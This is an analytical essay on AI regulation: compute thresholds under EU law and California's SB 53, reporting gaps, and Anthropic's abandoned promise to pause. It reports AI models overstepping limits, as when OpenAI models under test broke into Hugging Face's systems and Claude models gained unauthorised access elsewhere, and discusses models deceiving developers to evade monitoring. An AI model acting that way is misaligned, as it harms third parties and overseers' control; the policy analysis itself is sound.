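*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models the existing definitions will cover. Its 90 percent ranges for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It also expects each year to add more models than the year before.

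By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold, or about 13 a year since GPT-4 came out. Reaching 103 by the end of 2028, the lower end of the range, would take about 21 a year. That is a little over 50% faster than the pace so far, and an increase of that size seems very likely. Reaching the upper end of 306 would take about 79 a year, nearly six times the pace so far. Epoch AI's count is a minimum, because many developers don't disclose their training compute and some models never become public.

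Most of this growth happens because the threshold is fixed. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Their median forecast for that rule was 14 to 16 new models a year, with hardly any increase through 2028.

Whether 300 models is too many depends on why the EU is watching them. The Act is supposed to single out models comparable to the most advanced, and by 2028 most of the 300 won't be. The high count would not be a problem if the aim were to catch every model above a fixed level of ability. Developers of the less advanced models can ask for an exemption, but each will have to make its case and the Commission will have to read it. The number of developers also matters, because a hundred models from ten large companies would burden the industry much less than a hundred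 from a hundred start-ups.

### Claude models below 10^26

In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", used no more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic added that many used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training.

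Because the threshold is "greater than" 10^26 operations, these Claude models are not frontier models under California law. Counting their compute differently wouldn't change this, because the state also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Grok-3 does qualify, although some of the Claude models are much more capable.

The disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. A commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. If one of them is, Anthropic is a frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework, which only has to cover its frontier models. For a Claude model at or below 10^26, the company has no legal duty to publish a report or to tell the state about a critical incident. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

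Anthropic supported SB 53 and has its own safety policy, so the immediate loss from this gap may be small. But a less willing company that kept every model below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer, so even the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would not apply to it.

backslashN was more worried about international agreements. Some proposals assume that governments can let researchers publish better training methods because they will be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to build a dangerous model with them. If 10^26 operations are already enough to push the frontier, governments would have to monitor many more clusters, and sooner than the proposals assume.

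The law firm Orrick had raised the opposite possibility in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), noting that cheaper computing and heavy investment could push more models over the threshold and widen the law's scope. That may still happen, since companies keep building larger models as well as more efficient ones. But California's threshold rested on a forecast that frontier models would exceed 10^26 operations, and within the law's first year many of them did not.

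### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

"Reporting threshold" could mean the compute threshold or the kind of incident a developer must report. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

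| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Somebody gets at, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No, because the known harm was nowhere near this size |
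| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results | No; OpenAI arguably lost control, but without any known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three rows exclude the event regardless of how much compute the models used. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's August 2026 hearing paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*, supports this reading. It summarises reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, without mentioning deception.

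Deception is the only heading that requires neither injury nor huge property damage. Officials could have excluded the event under that heading by deciding that the models hadn't deceived OpenAI, that the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, or that the episode didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They could also have decided that the models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't normally publish how much compute it uses for training.

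The definition of an incident was therefore the main obstacle to reporting, and possibly the only one. A compute threshold of 10^25 would not have made the event reportable under the first three headings. The law also covers incidents during internal use, and the state's reporting form must include a question about them, so it did not matter that OpenAI was only testing the models.

An earlier draft might have covered the break-in. The committee's 2025 analysis lists changes made to answer opponents, including one that narrowed some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm". SB 1047 was also broader and would have required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to choose the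 narrower law. Wiener has a good case on this point, although SB 1047 also had a 10^26 threshold and would have missed any model below it.

Requiring actual harm spares developers from reporting every odd laboratory result, but it fits badly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks before policymakers have to act on them. A break-in that hurts nobody is the sort of early evidence they need. Legislators in effect used injury and property damage as a second proxy, this one for events worth knowing about, and it failed within the law's first year.

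### How the numbers can change

The EU has the quicker procedure. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that legislators have given it. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law without a new statute. Legislators expected the Commission to need this power, and named algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to use it.

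The Commission doesn't appear to have used it. In 2026, Ansari reported a recommendation to raise the threshold tenfold and gave 10^25 as the current number. The Commission is also under less pressure than California to change the threshold, because it can exempt or designate individual models instead.

California's procedure for updating its definitions became weaker with each version of the law. SB 1047 provided for a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. In July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 still allowed the Attorney General to update the definition of a "large developer" in the same way. By September, legislators had removed that power. The Department of Technology now recommends changes once a year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

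A reasonable argument for this is that changing the definition changes which companies have legal duties, and elected legislators are more accountable for that choice than a state lawyer. But California's own expert report of 2025, quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, had recommended "flexible and readily updated" thresholds. If the department recommends a new number in January 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, if efficiency triples each year, a developer could do with fewer than 10^25 operations what took 10^26 in September 2025.

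The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and California's register of agency reports showed no filing. The California Department of Technology promised to review only comments it received before 1 June 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face happened the following month, and McCandlish's disclosure came six months after the deadline. The department can still consider both, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

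The department must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of "frontier model" has to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the Claude figures are strong evidence that it no longer does so reliably. The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training, which favours a lower compute threshold over a test of capability.

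California's yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Even if the review fixed the compute threshold, a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in could still go unreported.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic wants Congress to pass a federal safety law with a compute threshold of 10^25 for large developers. A draft was circulating in Washington by October 2026. On 17 October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected on X that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, though he wrote that some of its ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies". *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces his post.

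Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Amodei had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. For example, a compliance cost of $1 million a year would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 10 percent for one earning $10 million. Anthropic would be among the companies that benefit from this difference.

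Falling computing prices support the word "eventually". At the rate of decline that Heim and Koessler cite, the training run of 10^25 operations that they priced at $7 million would now cost about $3 million, which many start-ups can raise.

McCandlish's disclosure, which came within days of Sacks's November remarks, weakens the other half of the argument. A Claude model trained with 10^26 operations is at ten times the proposed threshold, not a hundred, and many of the year's Claude models are even closer to it. Sacks may be right about the largest models, but if Congress raised the threshold to 10^26 to spare small companies, it would also exempt most of the models that Anthropic, a leading laboratory, released in 2026. A lower threshold would add to Anthropic's own duties, so its proposal isn't simply a way to burden competitors.

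A test of company size addresses Sacks's concern better than a higher compute threshold. California's $500 million threshold already spares a start-up most of the work, however large its model. The bill's effect on small companies therefore depends mainly on how strictly it defines a large developer and whether that definition stays strict. The drawback of a size test is that a small company with a dangerous model would escape the heavier duties. California's legislators openly accepted that risk, based on the forecast that such models were not yet a serious danger.

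OpenAI proposed a different kind of change in August 2026, when it asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

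OpenAI's amendment would fix the fault that the Hugging Face episode exposed, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. But it would not cover a model that deceived its own developer without accessing another company's systems. And because it applies only to frontier models, it would miss the same conduct by a model below the compute threshold. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If those models were trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, California would have no right to be told about such cases even under OpenAI's amendment.

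State officials have since proposed going further than OpenAI did. In November 2026 they recommended broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and release, and baseline state standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They also want the power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation that month (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

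## A forecast about rivals and governments: Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic based its safety duties on what its models could do rather than on a compute threshold, so that the duties would cover a dangerous model even if training it took little computing power. In September 2023 it promised to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. For the most capable models, it could keep that promise and stay in business only if rivals and governments took similar steps. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, largely because governments had not taken those steps.

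### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted precautions into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and linked them to capability thresholds. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 precautions, which included filters against misuse and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months, with a sixfold margin in scale, to get a warning before a model reached the next threshold.

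Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale, meaning to train more powerful models, outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for the next level. The blogger Zvi quoted this promise in April 2026 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says these precautions were meant to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The promise was therefore about absolute risk, meaning that Anthropic's models had to be acceptably safe whatever its competitors were doing.

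Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it was hard to specify precautions for models several generations away. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an online dialogue from late 2023, one participant called the policy an IOU "on the most important questions" and gave about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would fill in ASL-4 within two years, provided that no model needed ASL-3 before then. That condition failed in May 2025, when a model needed ASL-3. But in March 2025, Anthropic had already dropped its commitment to define each level's tests one level ahead.

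### The forecasts behind the promise

Anthropic explained in 2026 how it had expected the policy to work. When its tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold, it would put its own safeguards in place and use the results to persuade other companies and governments to act too. It hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or shape new laws. It expected that by the time its models needed the strictest precautions, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help coordinate a response.

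Anthropic was counting on help from rivals and governments. It recognised from the start that some of the later precautions, such as making a model highly resistant to misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to take alone. It had, in effect, promised to pause until those precautions were in place.

The plan was also less likely to work than any one of its parts, because it needed all of them. If recognisable thresholds, agreement about risk, similar policies at other companies and government action each had a 70 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 24 percent.

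### What held

The policy worked best inside the company. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the standard in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on this one. He thinks the company wouldn't have become so good at resisting jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) without a policy like it. Engineers, sales staff and outside partners all had to cooperate, and many of them had other priorities. With a written requirement, safety staff won arguments they might otherwise have lost. Karnofsky is less sure that this goal was worth all the effort.

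The security half of ASL-3 is weaker evidence. In the month it activated the standard, Anthropic changed it so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the plausible reason that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of stealing one would hardly add to it. Still, if a company can narrow a requirement just before having to meet it, the requirement puts less pressure on the company than the original wording implied. Zvi lists such changes among the policy's failures.

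OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies built classifiers against biological weapons. GovAI agrees with Anthropic that these frameworks also served as a foundation for regulation.

But rivals mostly copied the testing and paperwork, so Anthropic's forecast about them largely failed on the promise to pause. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments Zvi reproduces, described the substantive uptake elsewhere as "somewhat limited". A promise to pause matters much more to a competitor than a promise to test, because a competitor can safely slow down only if others will too.

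### Why the thresholds were hard to recognise

Anthropic found that its models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it. The clearest case was biology, where by early 2026 its models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly and easily. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't good evidence that it was high.

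Some invented figures show how both can be true. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the quick tests 95 percent of the time and a harmless one 70 percent of the time. A model that fails then has only a 4 percent chance of being dangerous, which is reassuring, while one that passes has about a 25 percent chance, slightly above the original 20 percent.

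Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Instead of relying only on that judgement, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

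Anthropic sensibly added the safeguards despite its uncertainty. A company can reasonably do that at a 25 percent chance of danger, but it can't expect a rival to give up revenue, or a legislature to restrict an industry, on the same evidence. So although Anthropic did what it had promised at the threshold, the forecast that crossing it would build agreement proved wrong.

Anthropic had already dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, since these could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Readers could have guessed from these changes that later thresholds would be unclear too.

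### Governments and the limits of one company

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that government action had been slow despite rapid advances in AI, and that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. The company had expected concern to grow naturally as models became more capable. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Zvi, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

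This forecast was more reasonable in September 2023 than it looks now. Leading scientists had begun to warn publicly about catastrophic risks from AI, Britain was about to host its AI summit at Bletchley Park, and President Biden was about to sign his executive order on AI. Karnofsky points out that anyone who extended that year's trend would have expected a very different 2026. The forecast may also prove to have been early, as California's proposals of November 2026 suggest.

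The delay mattered because of the higher safety levels. RAND, an American research institute, has defined a scale of security levels for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. In its report, RAND describes SL5 as "currently not possible" and expects that a company would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years the company's models would cross thresholds calling for protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's business so severely that the effect would be similar.

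Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Dropping the promise openly was more honest than keeping its wording and making it meaningless.

### What version 3.0 removed

Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a model until its own precautions make the risk acceptable. It still publishes the precautions it thinks dangerous capabilities call for, but as recommendations for the whole industry. It also lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons.

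Anthropic recommends that developers of AI that could automate research be able to protect their models even against well-resourced states and their own most senior staff. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all its critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for trouble, but it doesn't guarantee that this will be enough.

Two kinds of document replace the promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", and the company publicly grades its own progress on them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on rivals creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant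 to give Anthropic some independence from its investors, must also approve.

Anthropic's stated reason for giving up the promise is that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If careful companies paused and careless ones didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to do safety research. The argument is good if rivals are close behind and would carry on. But Anthropic conceded in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen", so its decision to drop the promise relied on a forecast about rivals, as the promise itself had.

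Anthropic's earlier policy, version 2, already let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did this, it had to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and put significant effort into asking the US government to regulate.

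That exception applied only after a rival had moved or was about to. In version 3.0 Anthropic reversed the default, so that it may go first unless certain conditions hold. Zvi objects most strongly to this change, because a company that follows a reckless competitor across a threshold may add little risk, while the first company to cross it adds a great deal.

### When Anthropic must still delay

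Version 3.0 has three terms that depend on competitors. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which at first meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
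| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

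Anthropic must therefore pause when it is far ahead, or when all its serious rivals are demonstrably careful. Neither condition looks likely to be met soon. The leading American companies are so close together that clear evidence of a lead is hard to find, and the second condition fails if even one competitor is careless or secretive. If five competitors each had an independent 70 percent chance of providing strong evidence of safety, the chance that all five would do so is about 17 percent.

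Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether a condition has been met. Karnofsky sees these terms as a signal of good intentions and doesn't expect them to solve the coordination problem. He thinks a stricter version, such as a duty to pause unless rivals prove they are careful, could force the company to make a sacrifice that nobody believed would help.

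Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, which it could already do without a policy saying so. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November seems to have been a voluntary pause of this kind. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

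Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which had covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team. It now covers models that a well-resourced team could use instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists. This definition is more specific and may be less ambiguous than the earlier thresholds, but testers will still have trouble showing that a model can replace a specialist.

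Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has stronger wording on pauses. The company now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where none of the three terms applies. But it used to promise ordinary staff the full text of each Risk Report, and it now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. That slightly weakens an internal check, because staff who can read a whole report are best placed to object to it.

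### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky says that when he worked on the idea with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, they wanted to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He denies that the policy was ever mainly a plan for one company to stop. He didn't expect a company to pause for long without a law requiring it, unless that company was far ahead. In its first article on such policies, METR suggested that companies include an exception in case their rivals were careless.

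He also expected the policy to change a great deal. It was the first draft of a new kind of risk management, and other large projects he had worked on had ended up almost unrecognisable from the original pitch.

Karnofsky also thinks rigid promises can do damage. If a company has to stop when it admits a model is dangerous, its staff are under pressure to conclude that the model isn't dangerous. They may also spend their time on whatever the policy requires when other work would reduce risk more. Karnofsky prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and he thought the old policy's requirements at the highest levels were nowhere near achievable.

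He thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would have made the company look deluded in the political climate of early 2026 and helped its competitors raise money and recruit. He can imagine future circumstances in which such a pause would be right, but he doesn't trust himself or anybody else to define them in advance.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a simpler version of the argument in a Time interview that Zvi quotes. He said Anthropic felt "that it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the new policy was a U-turn.

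Karnofsky's account of his own views seems accurate, and even his critics accept that he was consistent. Oliver Habryka, one of the most persistent, noted that Karnofsky had always described the policy as a weaker commitment than his colleagues did. But Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time only in 2025, so what he meant by such policies in 2023 doesn't settle what Anthropic led people to believe. He also concedes that the original text gave too strong an impression of a commitment to act alone.

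### What staff had told people

Habryka said that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He was asking because he believed Anthropic had broken an earlier assurance that it wouldn't advance the state of the art, and staff offered the policy as a firmer promise.

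In a public exchange, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence about pausing and called the complaint "exceedingly lazy". After Anthropic dropped the promise, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

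Hubinger is right that a rule can be clear and still be open to change, but this is a poor answer to the original critic, who wanted to know what Anthropic would do. One participant in the late-2023 dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* already thought that Anthropic's policy was being treated as two different things, a description of what the company expected to decide and a commitment that bound it to decide a certain way. If the policy was a description, Anthropic was forecasting its own conduct, and that forecast failed too.

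Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Karnofsky replied to similar complaints that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it.

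The critics' best evidence comes from inside the company. Thomas agreed that much of the 2023 text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. He thought the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment, but less than the earlier talk of not pushing the frontier. He disagreed that it had weakened the case for regulation. He also said that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 from January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it.

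There is strong evidence that Anthropic gave people the impression that its promise to pause was binding. There is less public evidence of how this impression affected what people did, although people seldom record why they took a job or held back a criticism.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" for a company with Anthropic's aims and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He didn't want the company to pause merely because it had once promised to. But he wanted people to hold it responsible for making the promise, and to stop describing its new intentions as commitments.

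Habryka also made a wider criticism, that people worried about AI had spent years on conditional commitments when they should have pressed governments to slow AI development directly. One participant in the discussion, who had earlier been more hopeful about such policies, conceded that Habryka's view had aged better but disagreed with other parts of his argument. Karnofsky answered that the same years were even more discouraging for people who wanted an immediate slowdown, since governments had shown almost no interest in one. The record up to early 2026 supports him on that point. Conditional pauses did worse than their supporters expected, as the concession shows, but pressing governments directly would not necessarily have done better.

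Chris Painter of METR raised a concern about the new approach that would apply even if Anthropic had never promised to pause. He feared that without a threshold that halts development, there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and there is no definite moment at which people become alarmed.

### A threshold met by forecast

Version 3.4 still has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons probably connected with automation. For the second condition to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, and it must be plausible that automation caused much of the increase and that the acceleration will continue.

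Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a company whose computing and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. To double its pace, the company would have to achieve a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, because progress also depends on other things, such as the supply of chips.

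Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has reached this point. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report on automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

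METR later got access to internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

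Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic's forecast was therefore part of the trigger, unlike in the earlier cases, where people chose a precaution because of a forecast.

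METR's estimate makes the forecast believable but doesn't confirm it. The estimate matches the policy's requirement of twice the earlier speed, but METR measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to the models' capabilities as a whole. AI may well improve faster at work with clear instructions and checkable answers than at deciding which research is worth doing. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

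A trigger based on expectation helps when progress is fast, since a company that waits for proof may act too late. But the company's own staff make the forecast, and they could delay it if meeting the threshold were expensive.

Meeting the threshold adds few obligations for Anthropic. It doesn't require a pause unless one of the terms about competitors also applies. The main new duty is outside review. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Since Anthropic was relying on what it expected from future models, it could argue that no existing model counts as highly capable yet.

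Under the 2025 version of the policy, a similar threshold required security that Karnofsky thought the company couldn't achieve in time. If Anthropic hadn't dropped the promise, it would probably have had to choose, less than nine months later, between pausing and invoking its exception for careless rivals. Karnofsky had argued that a company reports danger more honestly when the report doesn't force it to stop, and the November announcement is some evidence for that. It also supports his critics, because the old promise would have been tested at this point.

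## Whether a pledge still binds when its reason has failed

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause largely because governments hadn't acted as it had expected. The same argument for release could apply to any pledge that depends on a forecast:

1. A pledge exists for a purpose.
2. That purpose depended on a forecast.
3. The forecast has failed.
4. Keeping the pledge therefore serves nothing.
5. A pledge that serves nothing no longer binds its maker.

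The fifth step is easy to overlook, but without it the argument shows only that keeping the pledge is pointless. The pledge could still bind, because people sometimes owe it to each other to do pointless things.

### Testing the premises

Many pledges have more than one purpose, and a failed forecast may remove only one of them. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly to prevent misuse and partly to give the field practice at withholding a model. Anthropic's policy pushed its staff to build safeguards sooner, regardless of what governments were doing.

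The second premise does not distinguish forecasts about what a pledge will achieve from forecasts about how hard it will be to keep. Suppose a doctor promises to open on Sundays, expecting an epidemic and expecting a colleague to share the shifts. If the epidemic never comes, the Sunday hours serve nobody. If the colleague moves away, the doctor works harder, but patients benefit as much as before. Only the failed forecast about the epidemic supports step 4.

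Anthropic forecast both help from governments, which would have made the strictest precautions practical, and restraint by rivals, which would have made a pause more effective. Rivals' lack of restraint is the better argument for releasing Anthropic from its pledge, but it depends on what rivals would have done if Anthropic had paused.

The third premise is sometimes false. OpenAI stopped mentioning its promise to assist a competitor even though the race it had feared was under way. A forecast that came true can't release anyone from a pledge. If a forecast was only too early, the reason for the pledge may return, which is an argument for suspending the pledge rather than cancelling it.

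Step 4 doesn't follow even if the forecast was plainly false. Other people may have made plans around the pledge, and keeping it may make people more likely to believe its maker's next promise.

### Why promises bind

Whether step 5 is true depends on why promises bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) surveys the main answers, which differ on who can release a promisor and on what grounds.

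T. M. Scanlon bases promising on a duty not to manipulate people unfairly. His Principle F applies when one person deliberately leads another to expect some action, knows that the other wants to be assured of it, and acts to give that assurance, with good reason to think it has worked. Both must also know that these conditions hold. The first person must then do the action unless the second consents to their not doing it or there is some "special justification". Principle F doesn't name a failed forecast as an exception, so a company would have to show that the failure was serious enough to count as a special justification, or get consent from the people it had assured.

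Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a promise invites someone to rely on it, and that breaking it wrongs that person only if they suffer a loss. Scanlon thinks the disappointed expectation is enough. The difference matters for Anthropic because Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had made important plans based on its promise. Those specifics would determine whom the company wronged if Thomson is right, but if Scanlon is right, staff and critics who believed the promise have a complaint even if it changed nothing they did.

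Both accounts have trouble with promises that nobody believes. Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that a friend no longer expects the next one to be kept. If expectations create the obligation, this person seems to owe less than a reliable one would. A company could then owe less by revising its pledges often, which can't be right.

David Owens thinks people often want authority over what somebody else will do, as well as information about it. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require it. Suppose you promised because you expected rain, and the evening turns out dry. You still owe me the lift unless I release you. On this view, a failed forecast gives the promisor a good reason to ask for release, but not the power to release themselves.

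Seana Shiffrin also treats promising as a power to bind oneself, but bases it on our need to form relationships under conditions of equal respect. Shiffrin (2007) rejects the idea, in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, that a useful social convention is needed to explain this power. This is a theory of close relationships, so it fits a company and the public less well. But a company knows far more about its models than outsiders do, and if it alone decides when a promise has lapsed, outsiders depend on its goodwill just as they did before it promised.

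AI pledges fit these two views badly in one respect, because they seldom name anyone who could release the company from them. OpenAI, for example, declared its duty to humanity, which can't answer a request for release. Thomas Hobbes thought that a person bound only to himself isn't bound, since "he that can bind, can release". Habryka made much the same complaint about Anthropic's policy, that a commitment its maker can change at any time isn't a commitment. Karnofsky answered that he had started pushing for the new version in February 2025 and that the change took a year of hard work. His answer is evidence of friction inside the company, but nobody outside it had a say in the change.

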